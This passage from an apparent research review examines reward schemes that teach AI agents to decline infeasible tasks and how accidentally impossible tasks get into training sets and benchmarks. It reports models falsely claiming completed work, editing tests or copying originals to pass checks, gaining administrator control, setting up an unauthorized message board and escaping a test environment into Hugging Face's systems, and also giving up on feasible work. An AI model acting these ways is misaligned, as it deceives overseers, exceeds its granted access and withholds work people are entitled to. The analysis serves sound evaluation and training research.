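| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Without the fourth step, declining has a higher expected reward than attempting the task when 1 − *p*^*g* is larger than *p*, because an attempt earns 1 with probability *p*. This happens when the solve rate is below 0.5 for *g* = 1 and below about 0.245 for *g* = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues instead compare 1 − *p*^*g* with *p*^*g*, which would incorrectly put the second threshold at 0.03.

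The correction in step four compares the proportion of questions the agent declines in a batch with the expected proportion, which is the average of 1 − *p*^*g* over the batch. Suppose the base reward for declining a question is 0.24 and the expected proportion is 20%. If the agent declines 60% of the time, the reward for declining falls to −0.38, and if it declines 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.62. An agent that declines every question gets −1 for each one. To keep the reward steady, the method averages over recent batches and ignores small changes.

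This correction acts as a quota on declines that depends on how often the agent fails and on *g*, but not on how many tasks are infeasible.

After a warm start, setting *g* to 0.2 raised the agent's accuracy on the questions it answered from 55.9% to 66.2%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share it declined rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. A combined score rose from 0.556 to 0.585, which the paper reports as a gain of 2.9% in one place (percentage points) and 5.2% in another (relative).

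After a warm start, AWA-RL has a modest advantage over a fixed reward. With *g* = 0.25, the agent declined 22.5% of the questions and got 50.9% right, whereas with a fixed reward of 0.2 it declined 23.9% and got 48.8% right. The advantage is much larger when the agent is trained from scratch, because AWA-RL avoided the collapse. With *g* = 0.2, the from-scratch agent declined 24.6% and got 45.9% right. The quota may account for most of the improvement, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it separately from the question-specific reward.

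The results behind these averages differed widely among the three question sets. With *g* = 0.2, the warm-started agent declined 34% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 14% of those in MuSiQue, which it found much harder. Correct answers fell by 8 points on the first set and hardly changed on the second. The agent therefore wasn't simply declining whatever it found hardest, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

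### Penalties for wrong answers

Other researchers keep the reward for declining at zero and subtract a point for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for a confidence threshold of 50%, and it gives the same incentive as a fixed reward of 0.5 for declining with no penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point and declining earns *d*, then declining gives a higher expected reward than attempting the task when the solve rate is below (1 + *d*)/2.

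Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared several values of *d* for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with search results supplied:

| Reward for declining | Declining pays below a solve rate of | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | never | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
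| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a reward of 0 for declining raised accuracy above the untrained model's 48.8% and halved the number of wrong answers. On a subset that almost no method could answer, the trained model declined 84.5% of the questions.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, also subtracted a point for wrong answers, but their results on medical multiple-choice questions depended much more on the model:

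| Reward for declining | Declining pays below a solve rate of | 2-billion-parameter model: declined | 2-billion-parameter model: correct | 4-billion-parameter model: declined | 4-billion-parameter model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7.0% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

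Before training, the smaller model got about 47% of the questions right. If it couldn't tell which ones it would get right, it should decline nothing at the 37.5% threshold and everything at the 50% threshold, and it came close to doing that. The larger model got 67.5% right before training, so if it couldn't tell either, it should have answered everything even at the 65% threshold. Instead, it declined 41% of the questions and got 82% of the rest right, which suggests that it could partly tell which ones it would get wrong. The test had only about 100 questions.

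Penalties for wrong answers can also lead a model to decline every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions without search, again with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In one configuration, the model soon declined everything. They found that, among the groups of responses that affect declining, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and declines, which always encourages declining. Before training, the model got 39% of the questions right and 55% wrong, so its average reward was negative and declining everything would already have raised it.

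*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of this kind of collapse for models that start training with a negative average reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The paper shows that this penalty protects against collapse less than simplified analyses suggest.

Gao and colleagues reward declining only when none of the attempts in the group is correct, in which case a decline earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. If any attempt is correct, a decline gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. The group's results serve as an estimate of what the model can do, which stays up to date as the model improves, unlike an estimate made before training. Wei and colleagues had tried an extra reward for declining questions that the model had failed 256 times before training, but it made their method slightly worse.

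Gao and colleagues also begin with a stage in which half of the questions use a plain outcome reward, so that the model first learns to answer. When all the questions in this stage used the plain reward, the model stopped declining and never started again. With the half-and-half version, the model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and declined 40.6%. The paper compares this accuracy with the untrained model's 38.7%, but training with a plain outcome reward alone reached 56.3%.

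Changing the reward may not be enough to teach a model to decline if it rarely does so. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After training with only rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the model declined 0.5% of the puzzles. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of declines during training, but that may not be the whole reason, since the untrained model declined 13.9% of the test puzzles.

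The CaRL method turns failed attempts into the missing examples of declining. It keeps the reasoning of a failed attempt up to the final answer, adds an apology and has the model summarize what it tried. The rewritten attempt gets a reward of 0 and is used in training alongside the original, which gets −1. After this training, the model declined 37.2% of the puzzles, solved 61.0% and got about 2% wrong. A version with 14 billion parameters learned to decline from the rewards alone.

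Models trained with rewards for declining have generalized better to new material than models trained on examples of declining. Wei and colleagues tested their reward-trained model on school mathematics, which it hadn't trained on. It declined 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%. A model trained on example answers, with "I don't know" in place of the answers it didn't know, declined 91.3%. Guan and colleagues found a similar difference on Sudoku puzzles. Their reward-trained model declined 37% and solved 46%, about as many as before training, whereas a model trained on examples declined 95% and solved none.

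### Declining what is hard

These schemes reward an agent for declining tasks that it can't solve, which is different from recognizing tasks that nobody can solve. The difference is clearest in AWA-RL, where the agent had solved every training question at least once in a trial run, so every rewarded decline was a false give-up.

One question in their paper is how many miles of highway a particular Chinese city has. The agent worked out that the city was Nanjing and found the density of its highways, but not their total length. It replied "not enough information", which the paper presents as a well-justified abstention. If the question came from one of the three test sets, it has an answer that the agent hadn't found.

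Guan and colleagues give a similar example from Countdown. The numbers are 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44, and the target is 151. Their model gave up, apologized and reported that no valid expression it had tried gave the right result. But a solution exists:

(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 151.

Giving up was better than inventing a false solution, and "I couldn't solve it" was true. But a reply that included the apology would have earned the same reward if it had falsely claimed that the puzzle had no solution.

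Gao and colleagues' method has the same limitation. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 44% of the time, and the training then treats the question as beyond the model.

### Rewarding the correct reason

Liang and colleagues' Abstain-R1 uses different rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns −1. On an unanswerable question, declining earns 0.3, and the model gets another 0.7 if it also correctly explains what is missing. In one example, the model has to find *x*² + *y*, but the question defines only *x*. The correct explanation is that *y* is undefined, so a model that declines but gives a different explanation gets only 0.3.

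The bonus makes declining less rewarding for a model that can't name the problem. Suppose the model would solve the question 5% of the time if it were answerable. If the model can explain what is missing, declining has a higher expected reward than attempting an answer when the question is at least 51% likely to be unanswerable. If it can't, the threshold rises to 78%. An agent that declines only because it's stuck usually couldn't explain what is missing, so the higher threshold would apply.

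Another language model judged the explanations strictly. Of 174 sampled explanations for mathematics questions, a stronger model accepted 153, but the judge accepted only 59 of those 153. The trained model therefore often got a reward of 0.3 for declining with a good reason.

A bonus for the correct reason also had less effect than its size suggests. Removing it lowered the proportion of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the right reason from 55.1% to 50.2%. The worked examples before reinforcement learning had made a much larger difference, as the previous section described. The penalty for false give-ups mattered more:

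| Penalty for declining an answerable question | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Without a penalty, the model wrongly gave up on more than a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 0.5 prevented more than a third of these errors, and doubling it had little further effect.

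### What false give-ups cost

A false give-up does less harm if the agent would have failed anyway. The table below compares each model with a version that earned nothing for declining. As in the previous section, the fall in correct answers divided by the rise in declines estimates the share of extra declines that would otherwise have been correct answers. If an agent declined at random, this share would equal its normal rate of correct answers, which the last column shows.

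| Scheme | Rise in declines (points) | Fall in correct answers (points) | Declines that would have been correct | If it declined at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward of 0.2, warm-started search agent | 22.7 | 6.4 | 28% | 55% |
| Fixed reward of 0.6, warm-started search agent | 40.9 | 11.4 | 28% | 55% |
| AWA-RL with *g* = 0.2, warm-started search agent | 18.0 | 2.3 | 13% | 55% |
| TruthRL, factual questions with search results | 23.8 | 3.7 | 16% | 60% |
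| KARL, factual questions without search | 40.6 | 13.6 | 33% | 56% |
| CaRL, Countdown puzzles, 8 billion parameters | 36.8 | 3.1 | 8% | 64% |
| Abstain-R1, answerable questions | 19.9 | 10.3 | 52% | 68% |

All the models did better than random, so they tended to decline questions they would have got wrong. The tests differ too much to rank the schemes. In Countdown, for instance, difficulty depends heavily on how many numbers the puzzle contains, so the model can use that count to identify which puzzles it will probably fail.

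Abstain-R1 has the worst result in the table, even though it is the only scheme there that penalizes declining specifically on answerable questions throughout training. It is also the only one whose training included questions with missing information. Its model was learning to detect unanswerable questions, and it sometimes mistook questions it could have solved for unanswerable ones. The other models were learning to predict their own failures, which is the ability the table measures.

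### Rewarding an honest report of failure

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done.

The tasks were of three types. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle that the agent could not remove, such as missing network access. Others required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made to return error codes. The third type lacked something essential, such as the image that the user was asking about. OpenAI then measured how often each model's response misrepresented what it had done:

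| Test | GPT-5 (thinking version) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |

On AbstentionBench, GPT-5 also abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. These improvements are large, but the reward may not account for all of them because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

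OpenAI didn't publish a rate of false give-ups for these tests, and a model that admitted failure on every task would get a perfect score of 0% in the table. OpenAI's examples of infeasible programming tasks include some that were too large for the model to solve. A stronger model might solve them, so they may be hard rather than infeasible by the definition used here. If developers reuse these tasks to train a later model, they could reward it for giving up on work it can do.

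OpenAI still ran these deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking, along with a test for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The confirmation test comes closer to measuring needless hesitation, but a model that asks for confirmation hasn't declined the task.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a different approach, which scores honesty separately from success. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its response, listing what the response should have achieved and how well it did so. Another model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. One test was an impossible programming task, which required a script to run in essentially zero seconds.

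If the score for the confession doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded, the agent can try the task, fail, and still earn the full honesty reward. Trying also gives it a chance at the reward for success. Together these remove the incentive for false give-ups that a reward for declining creates. But the agent also has no reason to stop early on an infeasible task, so it may click through the drawing program's menus until it runs out of steps, and only then report that it found no DXF command.

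## Tasks that are impossible by accident

In the experiments described so far, developers knew which tasks were infeasible and could reward agents for declining them. Other infeasible tasks get into training sets and benchmarks without anyone noticing. The developer believes the task is feasible and the scoring program gives credit only for success, so an agent that correctly reports the problem earns nothing.

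### How tasks break

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident mentioned in the opening section. It describes several training tasks that were impossible by mistake. One required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using documents behind Google Drive links, but the agent had no internet access. Another depended on a protein database file that the agent couldn't reach. A third told the agent to publish a post on a local social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on April 22, 2025, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but it can't ensure that every task is solvable as intended because its training runs are so large and their infrastructure is so prone to faults and small configuration errors.

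A fault can also make a feasible task impossible for a single attempt. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for a coding agent in which the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150, although the agent hadn't become worse. Task setup had failed, so only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the scoring stage. Du and colleagues leave such attempts out of training, which removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts in their three main runs. Scoring these attempts as failures would have discouraged whatever the agent was doing when the environment broke.

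Coding tasks often break because their tests are wrong. Developers usually build these tasks from real changes to open-source programs. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and must pass hidden tests, most of which were written for the original change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In the second, the original change fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

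An agent can notice and report a dead link or a missing button, but not a flaw in tests it never sees, so even a perfectly honest agent will hand in a correct solution and score zero.

### What outcome reward teaches

When all eight attempts at an impossible task score 0, training doesn't change the agent, so it doesn't penalize an honest report.

That changes when one attempt succeeds through a workaround that the developer didn't intend. Training then encourages this attempt with an advantage of about 2.6 and discourages the other seven, including any that reported the problem. If four of eight attempts at a feasible task solve it properly and one uses the workaround, all five successes get an advantage of 0.77. The workaround therefore gets more than three times as much encouragement on the impossible task.

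Training on impossible tasks also never discourages a workaround, because when the workaround fails, every attempt in the group gets zero reward and the group has no effect. A workaround that succeeds in one attempt out of 100 will succeed at least once in about 8% of groups of eight, and those groups make it more common. Only a separate penalty, or feasible tasks on which the workaround fails and a proper attempt succeeds, can make it less common.

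In one such case that OpenAI found, the agent had to set the time of a post. It explored its environment, gained administrator control of the machine, changed the time from there, and was rewarded for this in training. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that such out-of-scope probing had become more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model most involved in the incident. The probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty.

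The trend fits the calculation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of impossible tasks. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without them, and the same model earned rewards for cheating on tasks that were probably feasible. In one of these tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy, but it found a way to copy the original instead.

Wrong hidden tests have a different effect. In the "get_annotation" example, an attempt can pass only if it uses that name, either through a lucky guess or because the model remembers the original program. If one attempt in eight passes, correct solutions with other names get the same negative advantage as bad ones, so training favours guessing and memory over good programming.

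### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models cheat to pass impossible tests. Its tasks come from two coding benchmarks, with tests that a language model changed to conflict with the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results for the same input. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the right score is 0%, and every pass shows that the agent cheated.

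The set based on SWE-bench has 349 tasks in each version, and the one based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, has 103. The agents could see and edit the tests, but were instructed not to modify them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that produced the results the tests checked for without doing what the instructions said. These models are from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, and the differences between conditions are more informative.

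- **Wording:** With an instruction to implement the function and pass all tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With an instruction to stop and explain flawed tests, it cheated on 1%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser instruction raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.
- **A way to stop:** When an agent could end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
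- **Repeated attempts:** Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

The results with the option to flag a task suggest that agents sometimes cheated because they had no other accepted way to finish. Zhong and colleagues report that the option lowered scores on the original tasks only slightly, so agents probably didn't often use it to avoid tasks that were merely difficult. Measuring how often agents flagged feasible tasks would have shown this directly.

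Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped some of the cheating.

The agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a program before it can cheat convincingly. If so, a low cheating rate on hard impossible tasks may only mean that the agents didn't understand the programs well enough to cheat.

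ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show where the tendency came from, but its results show how a developer could miss the problem in training. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the records of successful runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where they sometimes accepted an agent's explanation that it was keeping the program compatible with older versions.

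### The unsolved tasks of ExploitGym

The ExploitGym benchmark has 898 cybersecurity tasks, each built around a real flaw in a program. The agent has to show that an attacker could use the flaw to run code without authorization. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) warns that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, which would make those tasks impossible. The researchers don't have a known solution for every task, so they can't say which ones are impossible.

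OpenAI later examined its own results on the benchmark and found that, across many attempts, no model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Its agents rarely gave up on any task, and they used out-of-bounds methods more often as they went on. They also set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

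The agents eventually escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes this to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents.

Such persistence is to be expected when declining earns no reward and further tries carry no penalty. OpenAI gave some of the agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, and the agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the message board. It also found that agents could be more likely to join when the task was harder.

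The 93% figure shows that these agents looked for other routes when they got stuck, instead of reporting failure. It doesn't show that they recognized impossible tasks. An agent stuck on a very hard but feasible task has the same reason to look for help, and the 198 tasks probably include both kinds.

Instructions made a large difference here too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with its Codex harness and system prompt. The agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell, in some cases to less than 1% of its previous level.

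### Never solved is not the same as impossible

When Wang and colleagues published ExploitGym in May 2026, models had solved 239 of its tasks across all their experiments. By August, according to OpenAI's figures, at least one model had solved each of 700 tasks. So at least 461 (70%) of the 659 tasks that looked impossible in May were solvable.

The two counts may not use the same standard. Wang and colleagues counted a solution only if it used the flaw named in the task, whereas OpenAI refers only to correct answers. Some of the later answers may also have used methods that the benchmark's developers would reject. Even so, the list of unsolved tasks clearly got much shorter as models became stronger and had more time.

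Nobody knows how many of the remaining 198 are impossible. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each try will still fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time. A solution would prove that a task is feasible, but proving that it is impossible takes an argument about the task itself, such as a proof that the flaw gives an attacker no useful control.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, made the opposite mistake from OpenAI's agents by often stopping early after judging that a flaw was not exploitable. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Many of these judgments were probably wrong, since models later solved most of the benchmark.

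Stopping early was not obviously a bad decision, though, since it cut the average cost of a task from $21.76 to $3.40. In a test with a six-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. The weaker models would have been right to report that they couldn't solve a task, but they wrongly reported that no one could.

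### Audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problem reports in 12 public Python projects. Some of these tasks were impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three experts reviewed each task, and OpenAI selected 500 of them to form SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a second audit, of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

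| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't request | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of a benchmark that experts had already cleaned. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, after checking some of the tasks that none of the models it considered had solved. The estimates probably differ because the audits covered different numbers of tasks and the reviewers were not equally strict. Epoch AI notes that a looser criterion would bring its estimate closer to 5%.

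Some of the flawed tasks can be solved only by an agent that already knows something the task doesn't provide. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the program. A success on a flawed task can therefore be as misleading as a failure, since the agent may have seen the answer before.

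OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation after a further audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

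Some of these tasks are possible but have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers gave this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. Excluding these tasks, the two reviews flagged similar shares of the benchmark, about 25% and 23%. The remaining tasks have flaws that could make a correct solution fail, such as overly strict tests, missing requirements or a misleading description.

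Even these flaws don't always make a task impossible. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. At most about 560 tasks have no such flaw, so the model must have passed at least 25 or so of the flawed ones. It may have guessed the missing requirement, remembered the original solution or written its solution the way the tests expected.

### What filters throw away

Training sets contain far more tasks than experts can review by hand, so developers filter them automatically, most often by running the reference solution. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, requires the tests to fail on the original code and pass with the reference solution. This check catches missing files and broken environments, but not tests that are too strict. The "get_annotation" task passes it because the reference solution uses that name.

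Tests that give different results on identical code are another source of accidental failure. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter that reran the tests three times and discarded 6.8% of one pool of coding tasks and 9.4% of another. Three runs can easily miss such a test. If a test wrongly fails one time in ten, all three runs give the same result 73% of the time, but 50 runs almost always include differing results. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a filter that used 50 runs.

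Many developers also run a reference model on each task and drop the ones it never solves. Du and colleagues started with 21,681 coding tasks whose environment and tests they had already checked. An open model attempted each task four times. It never solved 72.7% of the tasks and solved 13.4% every time. Du and colleagues kept the 2,699 tasks that it solved one, two or three times.

The next experiment compared two training sets of 951 tasks each. The agent's average score on new tasks rose to 67.1% after training on the filtered set, but didn't improve after training on a random sample from the unfiltered pool. The filter makes training more efficient, since about 690 of the 951 unfiltered tasks would have been ones the reference model never solved. However, the experiment doesn't show how many of those were impossible.

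A filter of this kind removes hard tasks almost as reliably as impossible ones. If a reference model solves a task with probability *p* per attempt, the chance that it solves the task one to three times in four is 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴:

| Solve rate of the reference model | Chance that the filter keeps the task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 34% |

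The audit of SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how many sound tasks a developer could lose by dropping those an agent fails. Of the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, 82 were flawed. Dropping all 138 would also have removed 56 sound tasks that a stronger agent could learn from.

A more important exception to the table's first row is that an impossible task stays in the training set if the reference model can pass it by a workaround. If the workaround succeeds in 20% of attempts, the filter keeps the task 59% of the time. Filtering by solve rate therefore removes impossible tasks that the agent would have learned nothing from, but keeps some that reward illegitimate workarounds. It also keeps tasks with overly strict tests if the reference model remembers the original solution. Du and colleagues blocked some workarounds before training, for example by hiding a program's history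 from the agent and restricting its network access.

The tasks worth filtering out also change as the agent improves. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of groups in which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, mainly because there were more tasks that the agent solved on all eight attempts. Tasks that the filter had discarded as too hard might by then have been useful.

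In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Mavor-Parker and Daborn-Sargent (2026) train a small predictor of the agent's solve rate, which saves the time of running the agent on every new task, and use it to train a task generator. For one small model, the share of generated coding tasks at the right difficulty rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. But a developer still can't tell from a low predicted solve rate whether a task is impossible or just too hard.

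Developers can instead judge the task itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter in which language models check the description, tests and other parts of each task, three times per criterion, and any negative result leads to rejection. The models don't see the reference solution, because an agent wouldn't have it either. This should help catch requirements that appear only in the solution.

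Rejecting a task on a single negative verdict is a strict standard. If each check detects a real flaw 60% of the time, three independent checks will catch it 94% of the time. But if each check also wrongly flags 5% of sound tasks, the three together will reject 14% of sound tasks for each criterion. A judge may well find long, complicated tasks unclear more often than short ones, in which case this filter would also remove mostly hard tasks.

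In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), one model explores an environment and writes a task based on what it has just done. The method keeps the task only if every application and object named in it appeared during the exploration. In the drawing program, the model could export an SVG file and write a task about it, but it would have no DXF export to base a task on. This filter doesn't depend on how often the trained agent succeeds, so it can keep hard tasks. But the tasks can't go beyond what the exploring model managed to do.

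### Feasible tasks with the wrong label

A developer might keep the unsolved tasks, label them infeasible and reward the agent for declining them. This would reward honest reports, which a plain outcome reward does not, but it would also reward giving up on any feasible task mislabelled as infeasible. On such a task, declining earns 1 and a correct solution earns 0.

If tasks are labeled infeasible because a reference model fails every attempt, the wrong labels would fall mostly on hard tasks. Suppose a set of 1,000 tasks contains 50 impossible tasks, 200 hard ones with a solve rate of 5%, and 750 that the reference model always solves. After four attempts at each, about 163 of the hard tasks are still unsolved, so 77% of the "infeasible" labels are wrong. After 64 attempts, about 13% are wrong. An agent trained on these labels learns to give up on hard tasks that can be solved.

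A few wrong labels are enough to have this effect. By the earlier threshold rule, an agent that can't tell the tasks apart should decline all tasks with a 5% solve rate once about 5% of them are labeled "infeasible", unless false give-ups are penalized.

Correct labels can also go out of date. If a developer had labelled every unsolved ExploitGym task infeasible in May 2026 and trained a stronger model on those labels in August, about 70% of the labels would have been wrong by OpenAI's count. New tools can also make labels out of date, as with the OSWorld tasks described earlier.

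Tasks made impossible on purpose need the same care. Zhong and colleagues ran the original solution and an unchanged program against each altered SWE-bench test, and dropped the 8.8% of one-off tasks and 3.4% of conflicting tasks that either could still pass. Without that check, they would have counted some honest solutions as cheating. Training an agent to decline these tasks would have rewarded it for giving up on work it could do.
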